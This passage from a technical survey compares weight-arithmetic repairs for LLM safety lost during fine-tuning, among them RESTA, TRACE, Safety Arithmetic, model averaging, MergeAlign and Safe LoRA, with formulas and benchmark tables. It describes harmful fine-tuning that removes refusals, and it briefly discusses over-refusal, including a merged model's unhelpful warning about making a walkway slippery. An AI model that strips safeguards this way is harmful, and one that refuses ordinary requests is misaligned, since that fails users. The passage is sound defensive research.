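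RESTA did much worse after deliberately harmful training. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmful datasets and then applied RESTA with a coefficient of 1. After training on 100 harmful examples, RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99%. After 500 examples from another dataset, it raised the share only from 10% to 15%, and after 1,000 from a third, the share fell from 11% to 8%. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the share of safe answers after RESTA never exceeded 10%.

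One explanation is that the damage had become too large for the fixed coefficient to correct. Increasing $\gamma$ helped on the 500-example dataset but only partly solved the problem, since the safe share still reached only 74.4% and the same setting ruined another user's harmless fine-tune.

Li and colleagues trained a safety patch instead of using the difference between two checkpoints. Their method, TRACE, damages a model slightly with harmful examples, trains a LoRA patch to restore refusals and preserve performance on ordinary tasks, and repeats this as the damage grows. Adding the finished patch, with no coefficient to tune, gave 100% safe answers after all six harmful fine-tunes. A patch trained only on the undamaged model gave 16% safe answers, and one trained only on the most damaged version gave 9%.

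Plain addition can therefore work even after heavy damage, if the patch is fitted to models at many stages of that damage. TRACE's score may somewhat overstate its performance, because the patch learned one fixed refusal sentence and the tests did not cover over-refusal. But the patch barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the patched model was not refusing everything.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of too large a step. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations lowered its refusal rate on the harmful requests of HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. RESTA with a coefficient of 0.3 raised the HarmBench rate only to 60.0%, and lowered the refusal rate on another set, AdvBench, from 81.5% to 76.5%.

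Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.2 did better, raising refusals to 72.0% on HarmBench and 86.5% on AdvBench. But at full strength it cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy on medical exam questions to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Too large a coefficient can therefore damage a model's general abilities and make its refusals unreliable, rather than making it too cautious.

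### When adding and subtracting are the same

Many papers describe the repair as removing harm instead of adding safety. If $\theta_{\text{harm}}$ is again the compliant copy, the harm vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{harm}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}}$, which is exactly the safety vector with its sign reversed, so

$$\theta + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{harm}}) = \theta - \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{harm}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}}).$$

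Because both sides give the same value for every weight, *LSSF* can treat the change from harmful training as an "inverse safety vector", Djuhera and colleagues can describe RESTA as subtracting an unsafe model, and *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) can classify it as "task forgetting". *SAFEPATH* (2025) uses subtraction with a coefficient of 1 as a baseline for reasoning models. When the target is the original model, this gives $2\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{harm}}$, a point as far from the original as the harmful copy but on the opposite side.

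Adding $\gamma\delta$ and subtracting $\beta\tau$ give the same weights only if $\gamma\delta = -\beta\tau$, which requires the two vectors to point in exactly opposite directions. This would rarely hold if $\delta$ came from safety training and $\tau$ from a separate round of harmful training. For instance, Liang and colleagues' changes towards and away from harmlessness were only partly opposite, so adding one and subtracting the other would produce noticeably different models.

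Keeping only the largest entries of a vector preserves the equivalence as long as "largest" refers to absolute value, because flipping the vector's sign does not change which entries are kept.

Subtracting a harm vector from a damaged fine-tune is meant to undo a loss of safety. The original aligned model has no such loss, so $\lambda$ is zero and any positive coefficient overshoots. Subtracting the vector from that model can still be useful, because it may not have been very safe, but RESTA's equations then don't determine how large the coefficient should be.

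### Safety Arithmetic

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a harm vector from both kinds of target, then corrects the activations. The paper applies this method to original aligned models, task fine-tunes, and models after a knowledge edit, which changes a few weights to insert a new fact.

The first stage, Harm Direction Removal, starts by fine-tuning the aligned model on NicheHazardQA, a set of about 388 harmful questions with harmful answers. The difference from the aligned model is the harm vector $\tau$. Hazra and colleagues keep the 10% of its entries with the largest absolute values, set the others to zero, and subtract the result from the target:

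$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{target}} - \beta\,\tau_{\text{top 10\%}}, \qquad 2 \le \beta \le 3 .$$

They kept 10% of the vector because general knowledge (measured by MMLU) fell when they kept more. In an edited model, they change only the edited layer and the layers next to it.

The second stage, Safety Alignment, is a form of activation steering. Hazra and colleagues take about 30 harmful questions and pair each with a harmful answer and with a safe one. They run both versions through $\hat\theta$, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and subtract the harmful version from the safe one. Let $v$ be the single direction that best captures these differences. While the model runs, they add a little of $v$ to the activations $h$ at every layer and token, and then restore their original length:

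$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.12 .$$

The full method therefore needs software that can intervene while the model is running, whereas RESTA produces an ordinary set of weights.

The next table shows the ASR on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4. WizardMath and LlamaMath are fine-tuned for mathematics, and EvolCodeAlpaca is fine-tuned for programming. The last row is Llama-2 after a harmless knowledge edit that made it less safe.

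| Model | Before repair | Whole harm vector subtracted | Top 10% subtracted | Activations only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.8% | 21.7% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 63.1% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 59.8% | 62.1% | 88.1% | 51.5% |
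| Edited Llama-2 | 25.2% | 17.1% | 12.3% | 15.4% | 6.0% |

On the two original models, subtracting the harm vector from the weights and steering the activations each helped by a similar amount, and doing both helped considerably more. On the fine-tunes, most of the improvement came from changing the weights. Steering alone did nothing for WizardMath, but it lowered the model's ASR by another 14 points once the harm vector had been subtracted. Even so, two of the three fine-tunes answered more than a third of the harmful requests.

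Pruning the harm vector mattered most on the original models, where subtracting the whole vector slightly increased the ASR. Pruning made little difference on WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca. Since Hazra and colleagues did not search systematically for the best settings, a different coefficient might have made the whole vector work better.

The harm vector came from NicheHazardQA, which was also one of the five test sets, so the other four are a fairer test. On HarmfulQA, the full method reduced the ASR of Llama-2 from 24.0% to 6.8% and that of the edited Llama-2 from 25.2% to 1.1%, although the weight step changed at most a few neighbouring layers in the edited model. On HEx-PHI, EvolCodeAlpaca's ASR fell only from 81.2% to 65.8%.

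These figures are not comparable with those for RESTA. Before any repair, Hazra and colleagues measured an ASR of 19.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 1.5% for the same model on 200 AdvBench requests, also with GPT-4 as judge. One possible reason is that Hazra and colleagues instructed the model to provide only the answer, which could discourage refusals.

Safety Arithmetic reduced over-refusal in four of six models. On the safe prompts of XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama-2, from 6.1% to 2.6% for WizardMath, from 10.4% to 7.4% for LlamaMath and from 7.4% to 5.7% for EvolCodeAlpaca. It stayed at 16.1% for the edited model and rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral, apparently because of a single extra refusal. The method therefore didn't lower ASR simply by making the models refuse more of everything. Some of the improvement could come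 from vague or evasive answers, which GPT-4 would count as safe and XSTest would not count as refusals.

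## Interpolation, scaling coefficients and the cost in task skill

RESTA and Safety Arithmetic both need an extra round of training on harmful examples. A simpler repair needs only the models from before and after fine-tuning, and averages their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}}), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

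The second form shows that averaging only shrinks the fine-tuning change. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the model keeps half of every change, whether it helped the task or weakened refusal. For a LoRA fine-tune, averaging multiplies the learned correction $BA$ by $\alpha$.

Adding a safety vector keeps the full fine-tuning change and also moves the weights in a new direction. In the toy example below, which has three weights, the task depends only on the first and refusal only on the second. The safety vector is imperfect, so it changes all three.

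| | Weight 1 (task) | Weight 2 (refusal) | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Safety vector | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tuned plus half the safety vector | 1.35 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Fine-tuned plus the whole vector | 1.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned plus twice the vector | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

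Averaging and adding half the vector both recover half of the lost refusal, but averaging loses half of the task change, while the addition loses only an eighth. Recovering all of the refusal by averaging would mean returning to the original model, whereas adding the whole vector still keeps three quarters of the task change. However, the addition moves the third weight to a value that neither model had, and a real model might not work well there. Adding twice the vector overshoots on refusal and loses half of the task change, as much as averaging did.

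Averaging is also a special case of adding a safety vector. If the fine-tuned model serves as the less safe model, the vector is $\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, and adding $\gamma$ times this vector gives the average with $\alpha = 1-\gamma$. Computing this vector requires no harmful data, but the vector contains the reverse of everything the model learned for the task.

### Averaging a fine-tune with its original model

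If skill and safety both changed in proportion to $\alpha$, averaging would be a poor bargain, with half the skill lost for half the safety regained. There is a reason to expect better. Fine-tuning ends near a minimum of the task loss, where a small step in any direction costs little. If the aligned model is similarly near a minimum of a loss that penalises harmful answers, then to second order

$$L_{\text{task}}(\alpha)-L_{\text{task}}(1)\approx(1-\alpha)^2\,\Delta_{\text{task}}, \qquad L_{\text{harm}}(\alpha)-L_{\text{harm}}(0)\approx\alpha^2\,\Delta_{\text{harm}},$$

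where each $\Delta$ is the full difference in that loss between the two models. At the midpoint, the model would keep three quarters of the task improvement and lose three quarters of the added harmfulness. Real curves need not be quadratic over this distance, and accuracy and ASR are not losses, so this is only a rough guide.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained LoRA fine-tunes for reasoning, medical advice, programming and calling software tools, with three random seeds each, and tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning raised the ASR in every setting. Averaging often brought it close to the original level while maintaining or improving the task score. Dropout and weight decay, two standard regularization methods,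 reduced the ASR only slightly.

Farn and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by task performance on separate validation data, without using safety data. They did not include $\alpha = 1$ in the search, so even the setting with the best task score moved the model at least a tenth of the way back toward the original. Averaging also restored most of Llama-3's ability to follow detailed instructions, which the reasoning and medical training had damaged. This fits the arithmetic, since averaging shrinks every side effect of fine-tuning, including the loss of refusal. Averaging helped at all the sizes they tested, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so the results don't cover jailbreaks.

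Djuhera and colleagues compared a similar merge with RESTA, using a coefficient of 0.5 for both. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) and the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm.

| Model and task | Accuracy: original | Fine-tuned | Averaged | RESTA | Unsafe: fine-tuned | Averaged | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7% | 27.4% | 25.9% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
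| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2% | 72.6% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 74.2% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 75.7% | 23.5% | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 60.7% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
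| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.2% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 20.2% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

Averaging kept between 50% and 93% of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning, with a median a little over 70%. It reversed at least 56% of the increase in unsafe answers, with a median a little over 80%. Both medians are close to the three quarters expected from the quadratic argument. The worst case was Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K, where averaging lost half of a 22-point gain and reversed only about half of the increase in unsafe answers.

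This may not have been exactly Farn and colleagues' method. Taken literally, Djuhera and colleagues' formula is not an average, because it adds half of the aligned model's weights to the fine-tuned weights without scaling down the fine-tuned weights.

### Adding an alignment vector to a specialist model

Some specialist models come from a base model through further training on technical text, and never had safety training. There is then no aligned version of the specialist to go back to. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed MergeAlign for this situation. It adds two differences to the shared base model, one for the specialist and one for an aligned general model:

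$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{expert}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{expert}} + (\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The method adds both differences at full size, so it is addition, although the paper describes it as interpolation. The arithmetic is the same as in *Chat Vector*, with a medical or financial model in place of a Chinese one.

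Thakkar and colleagues used two specialist models built on Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. They compared MergeAlign with SLERP, which they applied to the full weights of the specialist and the aligned model, and with ORPO, a form of preference training that they applied through LoRA. The task score for each subject is the average over five tests, and the safety score is the share of safe answers to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.

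| | Medicine: task | Medicine: safe | Finance: task | Finance: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| Specialist after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3% | 73.2 | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

MergeAlign made both specialists nearly as safe as the aligned model and lowered their average task scores by less than half a point, but scores on individual tests changed more. In finance, the score on ConvFinQA, which asks questions about financial reports, fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while the score on a sentiment test rose from 65.6 to 74.3. Someone who needed the model for financial reports would consider that drop substantial.

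Reducing either coefficient below 1 made the results worse, and Thakkar and colleagues did not try values above 1. Adding the difference between an aligned model and its base also made a Qwen-2.5 programming model safer with little loss of skill, but it made the mathematical counterpart worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The mathematical model may also have moved further from the base, so that its own difference from the base interfered more with the one being added.

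### Reading a coefficient sweep

A coefficient sweep repeats a repair at many settings and measures safety and task performance each time. If $S(c)$ is the safety score at setting $c$ and $U(c)$ is the task score, the safety–utility frontier is

$$F(s)=\max\{\,U(c) : S(c)\ge s\,\}.$$

One method has a better frontier than another if it achieves a higher task score at each level of safety in the range that matters. If method A is safer and method B has a higher task score in a single test, a larger coefficient might give B the same safety and task score as A.

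Thakkar and colleagues' tests of SLERP on the medical model show the difference between trading skill for safety and improving both. With 70% of the weight on the aligned model, the merge scored 61.7 on medicine and 88.5% on safety. With 70% on the specialist, it scored 62.1 and 79.4%, gaining about half a point of medical skill but losing about nine points of safety. They then varied the weights by depth, so that the first and last layers came from the aligned model and the middle ones from the specialist. This merge scored 62.2 and 92.3%, better than both uniform merges on both measures, which is evidence of a better frontier. In finance, however, the layered merge was the safest of the three but scored a point lower on the task than the best uniform merge.

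How averaging compares with RESTA depends on the model. In all four Qwen runs, averaging gave higher accuracy and fewer unsafe answers. In the four Llama runs, RESTA was safer but less accurate, so RESTA with a smaller coefficient might have matched averaging. Methods are easier to compare when they are equally safe. For Llama-2 on PubMedQA, averaging and the selective merge that Djuhera and colleagues propose both left 8.1% of answers unsafe, but the selective merge had an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 64.5% for averaging.

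Bhardwaj and colleagues varied RESTA's scaling coefficient $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 on the model they had fine-tuned on Chinese Alpaca. Safety rose to the level of the original Llama-2, while the task score stayed close to that of the fine-tuned model. At their usual setting of 0.5, the LoRA version still gave unsafe answers to 15% of the questions, so a larger coefficient looks better for this model.

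Both measures in that sweep favour the method. The safety questions and the questions used for the vector both came from CatQA. The task test was XCOPA, in which a model chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event. Fine-tuning had raised the LoRA model's score on it only from 61.4 to 65.0, so a repair that erased the whole gain would lower the score by just 3.6 points. A flat line on this test is therefore weak evidence about tasks where fine-tuning makes a large difference.

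Choosing the coefficient on the test benchmark makes a method look better than it is, because the best score is partly due to chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true ASR of 10%. On the 330 questions of HEx-PHI, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the ten results would be about 7.5% on average. The bias is smaller in practice, because all settings are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated. A coefficient can also suit the particular kinds of harm in one benchmark and work less well on others.

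Choosing the coefficient on separate data and then testing it once avoids the bias of tuning on the test set. Farn and colleagues did this for task performance. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one coefficient for all five datasets, which limits the bias. Djuhera and colleagues tuned both RESTA's coefficient and their own method on benchmarks from their final comparison, using PubMedQA, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI for RESTA. They tried RESTA coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5 and found 0.5 best. Because 0.5 was the top of the range, a larger value might have been safer still, though it would probably have reduced accuracy further.

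### Why the reported cost of RESTA varies

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA reduced task performance by an average of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. These are relative losses, and the average absolute losses are only about 0.8 and 0.1 points. Other groups found much larger losses, as the next table shows for LoRA fine-tunes.

| Test by | Model | Task | Coefficient | Score before repair | After |
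|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.5 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Programming | 0.5 | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.5 | 27.4% | 24.9% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | PubMedQA | 0.5 | 72.6% | 57.1% |
| *LSSF* | Qwen2.5-7B | AG's News | 1 | 91% | 92% |
| *LSSF* | Qwen2.5-7B | Yahoo Answers | 1 | 68% | 63% |
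| *LSSF* | Llama-3.1-8B | AG's News | 1 | 86% | 69% |
| *LSSF* | Llama-3.1-8B | Yahoo Answers | 1 | 63% | 25% |

Llama-2's accuracy on PubMedQA fell to 57.1%, barely above the 55.2% it scored before fine-tuning. RESTA kept 8% to 48% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning across Djuhera and colleagues' eight runs, compared with 67% to 100% in Bhardwaj and colleagues' five LoRA runs.

A second-order approximation helps to explain the spread. Near a minimum of the task loss, adding $\gamma\delta$ raises the loss by about

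$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^2\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The cost therefore depends on the coefficient, on the length and direction of the vector, and on how sensitive the particular model and task are to a change in that direction.

The two GSM8K results for Llama-2 probably differ because of the vector. Both groups used the same model, LoRA and a coefficient of 0.5, but one found no loss and the other lost about half of the gain from fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues could not obtain the data behind the original vector, so they used AdvBench and HarmfulQA instead. The training settings also differed, which affects the length of the vector. A published coefficient is therefore hard to reuse unless the paper also gives the length $\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert$ of the step.

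The vector's direction probably matters as well. In Djuhera and colleagues' runs, RESTA lowered scores on MMLU and on a test of instruction-following by at most 1.2 points, so it mainly removed what the models had just learned rather than damaging them generally. This may be because harmful fine-tuning and task fine-tuning both teach a chat model to give a direct answer in a fixed format, so subtracting the effect of one would undo part of the other.

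*LSSF* used a coefficient of 1, twice Bhardwaj and colleagues' setting. For the same vector, the approximation predicts four times the loss in task skill. However, the coefficient can't explain the differences within *LSSF*, where Qwen2.5 lost five points on Yahoo Answers and Llama-3.1 lost 38 with the same coefficient. The loss also varied by task. Yahoo Answers requires sorting questions into ten topics. On AG's News, which has only four, Llama-3.1 lost 17 points and Qwen2.5 lost none.

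Llama-3.1's accuracy on Yahoo Answers collapsed after the repair, yet the model still refused only 33% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 4%. The fine-tuning data in these experiments included harmful examples, so there was more damage to repair than in the other two papers. But the loss of accuracy suggests that the coefficient was already too large, as when Seth and colleagues added a vector at full strength and their model lost both refusals and medical knowledge. A smaller coefficient could have improved both safety and skill.

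### Damage that average scores can miss

Merged models can score well on both measures in a sweep and still produce flawed text. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, studied sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, merged with task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES. They found that merging could cause localised text degeneration, which usually means repetitive or incoherent output, even when overall performance appeared to improve.

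Their experiments covered both interpolation and extrapolation, which continues past one of the models instead of stopping between them. *Extrapolation Merging* explains the reasoning behind the latter. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) describes a method that treats a model after preference training as a blend of its earlier version and an unknown, better model, and then estimates the better one by extending the line:

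$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{after}} + \beta\,(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}), \qquad \beta>0 .$$

Adding a safety vector to an already aligned model is the same kind of step. Qing and colleagues found that interpolation can also degrade text, so staying between two working models does not guarantee fluent output.

Degeneration is easy to miss in the usual tests. Multiple-choice benchmarks do not require long answers, and a safety judge may count a garbled reply to a harmful request as safe, so a falling ASR could partly reflect worse writing. Reading a sample of long answers at each coefficient, or measuring how repetitive they are, would help to distinguish degeneration from improved safety.

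There is less evidence on over-refusal. Over-refusal seems likely to rise with the coefficient once a repair takes the model past its original level of safety, as in the last row of the toy example. Averaging should carry less of this risk, because the averaged model lies between the fine-tuned model and the original. But the sweeps by Farn and colleagues and by Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Thakkar and colleagues did not test such prompts either.

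In one of Thakkar and colleagues' examples, a specialist model asked how to make a walkway slippery listed methods, while its merged version warned that doing so can be dangerous. The warning counts as an improvement in safety, but it could be unhelpful to someone preparing a film set or testing shoes. A sweep that measures only ASR and task accuracy would favour the more cautious model even when its caution is unhelpful.

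## Repairing only selected layers

RESTA and averaging apply one coefficient to the whole model. If fine-tuning weakened refusal mainly in certain layers, changing the others reduces task skill for little gain in safety. A selective repair tests each layer and changes only the ones that fail. Finding a test that picks the right layers is hard.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a test that needs no data and no further training, only the published weights of the base and aligned models. A "layer" here means one weight matrix to which LoRA adds a correction $\Delta W$. The method treats each one separately:

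1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Build a matrix that projects an update onto the directions in $V$, $\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between the update $\Delta W$ and its projected version $\hat C\,\Delta W$.
4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave it alone.

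The idea is that an update pointing away from the directions of alignment is probably the one that damages safety. Computing $\hat C$ took about 2.2 seconds per matrix, so Hsu and colleagues also offer a fast version that takes 0.009 seconds:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$.

They tested the method on models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, on Alpaca, and on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples. In the table, usefulness is a score from 1 to 10 for general answers (MT-Bench) in the first three rows, and word overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1) in the last three. They used a list of refusal phrases to determine the ASR.

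| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR: original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Usefulness: original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful only | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful only | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixed | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | 34.00% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
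| Llama-3-8B | Mixed | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | 28.66% | 49.37% | 49.04% |
| Gemma | Mixed | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | 32.38% | 49.95% | 46.49% |

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in every layer, and both models returned almost exactly to their original scores. This is a weak test of the method because the models learned nothing worth keeping from the harmful examples, so deleting the LoRA update would have worked just as well.

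The mixed data are more informative because the repair has to preserve a new skill. With $\tau = 0.35$, the method replaced 7 of the 64 updates in Llama-2 (about 11%) and removed most of the damage, while lowering summary quality by less than one point. Llama-3 needed replacements in about 35% of its layers. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's weaker alignment, which would make $V$ a poorer guide. Gemma still answered a third of the harmful requests after the repair.

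The number of layers also depended on how much of the training data was harmful. Hsu and colleagues replaced 7 updates in Llama-2 when the harmful share was 10%, 18 when it was 30%, and 34 when it was 50%. The ASR after repair stayed between 9% and 12%. Someone repairing a stranger's fine-tune wouldn't know the harmful share and would have to find the right number by testing the model on harmful prompts, so the method would need some data.

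### What the projection does

The formula for $\hat C$ is the standard projection onto the column space of $V$, the set of output directions that $V$ can produce. It keeps the part of an update inside that space and removes the rest. But if $V$ is square and invertible, its column space contains every direction, and

$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I .$$

The projection is then the identity, so every update scores exactly 1, no layer fails, and a replacement would change nothing. The value matrices in Llama-3-8B are not square (1,024 outputs by 4,096 inputs), so $V^\top V$ has no inverse for them. Using a pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, again gives the identity if all 1,024 rows of $V$ are independent.

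Whether this happens depends on the rank of $V$, the number of independent directions it contains. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) measured the rank of the difference between instruction-tuned and pretrained weights in Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. Every matrix had full or very nearly full rank except Gemma's token embedding, which Safe LoRA doesn't modify.

Other evidence also suggests a high rank. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes the weight changes from full-model safety training as relatively high-rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Llama-2-7B was trained further on code, and about half of the 4,096 directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance in the change to one query matrix. None of this evidence comes from measuring Llama-2-Chat minus Llama-2, but a low-rank $V$ there would be surprising. Even with a rank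 of 4,000 out of 4,096, a randomly oriented update would keep 98% of its squared length and score 0.99.

One result from Hsu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. On the harmful examples, GPT-4 graded Llama-2's answers 4.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exact projection lowered the grade to 1.18. An identity matrix would have left it at 4.66. Numerical error could explain the drop. Forming $V^\top V$ squares the singular values of $V$ (defined below), so in 32-bit arithmetic any singular value smaller than about 1/3,000 of the largest is lost to rounding, and the computed inverse can be badly wrong. Alternatively, the code may have cut off small singular values, or this $V$ may really have low rank.

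The fast version, which produced the better results, is not a projection. Any matrix can be written as

$$V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top ,$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular output directions, the $v_k$ are perpendicular input directions, and each singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the change along that pair. It follows that

$$C = \frac{1}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k u_k^\top .$$

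$C$ multiplies each component of the update by $\sigma_k^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, whereas a projection would multiply it by 1 or 0. For example, if $V = \mathrm{diag}(0.3,\,0.1)$, meaning alignment changed the first direction three times as strongly as the second, then $C$ is about $\mathrm{diag}(0.285,\,0.032)$.

| Update | After multiplication by $C$ | Score $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.285, 0) | 1 |
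| (0, 1) | (0, 0.032) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0.285, 0.032) | 0.78 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.285, 0) | 1 |

An update in the strongest direction of alignment and an update in the weakest both get a perfect score, while their sum gets 0.78. To see why, let $p_k$ be the share of the update's squared length that lies along $u_k$. The score works out as

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k p_k\sigma_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k\sigma_k^4}} ,$$

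which is the mean of the squared singular values divided by their root mean square, both weighted by where the update lies. It equals 1 whenever the update stays among directions of equal strength, and falls when the update is spread over directions of very different strengths.

The sign of the update doesn't affect $\rho$ either, as the last row shows. This is a serious problem if $\rho$ is read as a measure of safety. The update $-V$ would return a matrix to its base weights and undo all of its alignment, yet in the toy example it scores 0.96, the same as $+V$, and would pass even a strict threshold.

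A low $\rho$ can still be a reasonable sign that fine-tuning changed the weights in different directions from alignment, if a few singular values of $V$ are much larger than the rest. In that case, $\rho$ is roughly the square root of the share of the update that lies in those few directions, provided the share isn't tiny. A score below 0.35 then means that less than about 12% of the update lies there. But a low score doesn't show that the update is unsafe, because $V$ contains much more than safety.

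Thresholds don't carry over between models because, under this formula, the scores depend on how uneven the singular values are. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35, and their released code defaults to 0.5. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) got poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, then switched to Zephyr-7B and needed thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95.

$C$ also shrinks the update, probably by a lot. Its multipliers $\sigma_k^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$ sum to $\lVert V\rVert_F$, so their average over $n$ output directions is $\lVert V\rVert_F/n$. If $n = 4{,}096$ and $\lVert V\rVert_F = 4$, for example, the average multiplier is about 0.001. An update concentrated in the strongest directions would keep more, but for most updates, "projecting" a layer would nearly delete what it learned. This fits the results on purely harmful data, where replacing every layer gave back the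 original model.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera and colleagues keep Safe LoRA's test, in its fast form, but change what happens to a layer that fails. They first make a safety-tuned model by training a second LoRA on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. Each failing update $\Delta W_f$ is then mixed with the corresponding update $\Delta W_s$ from that model:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s .$$

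The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.6 and 0.9, so a failing layer keeps most of its task fine-tuning and takes on a modest part of the safety training. The safety-tuned model doesn't depend on the task, so one is enough for many fine-tunes of the same original model.

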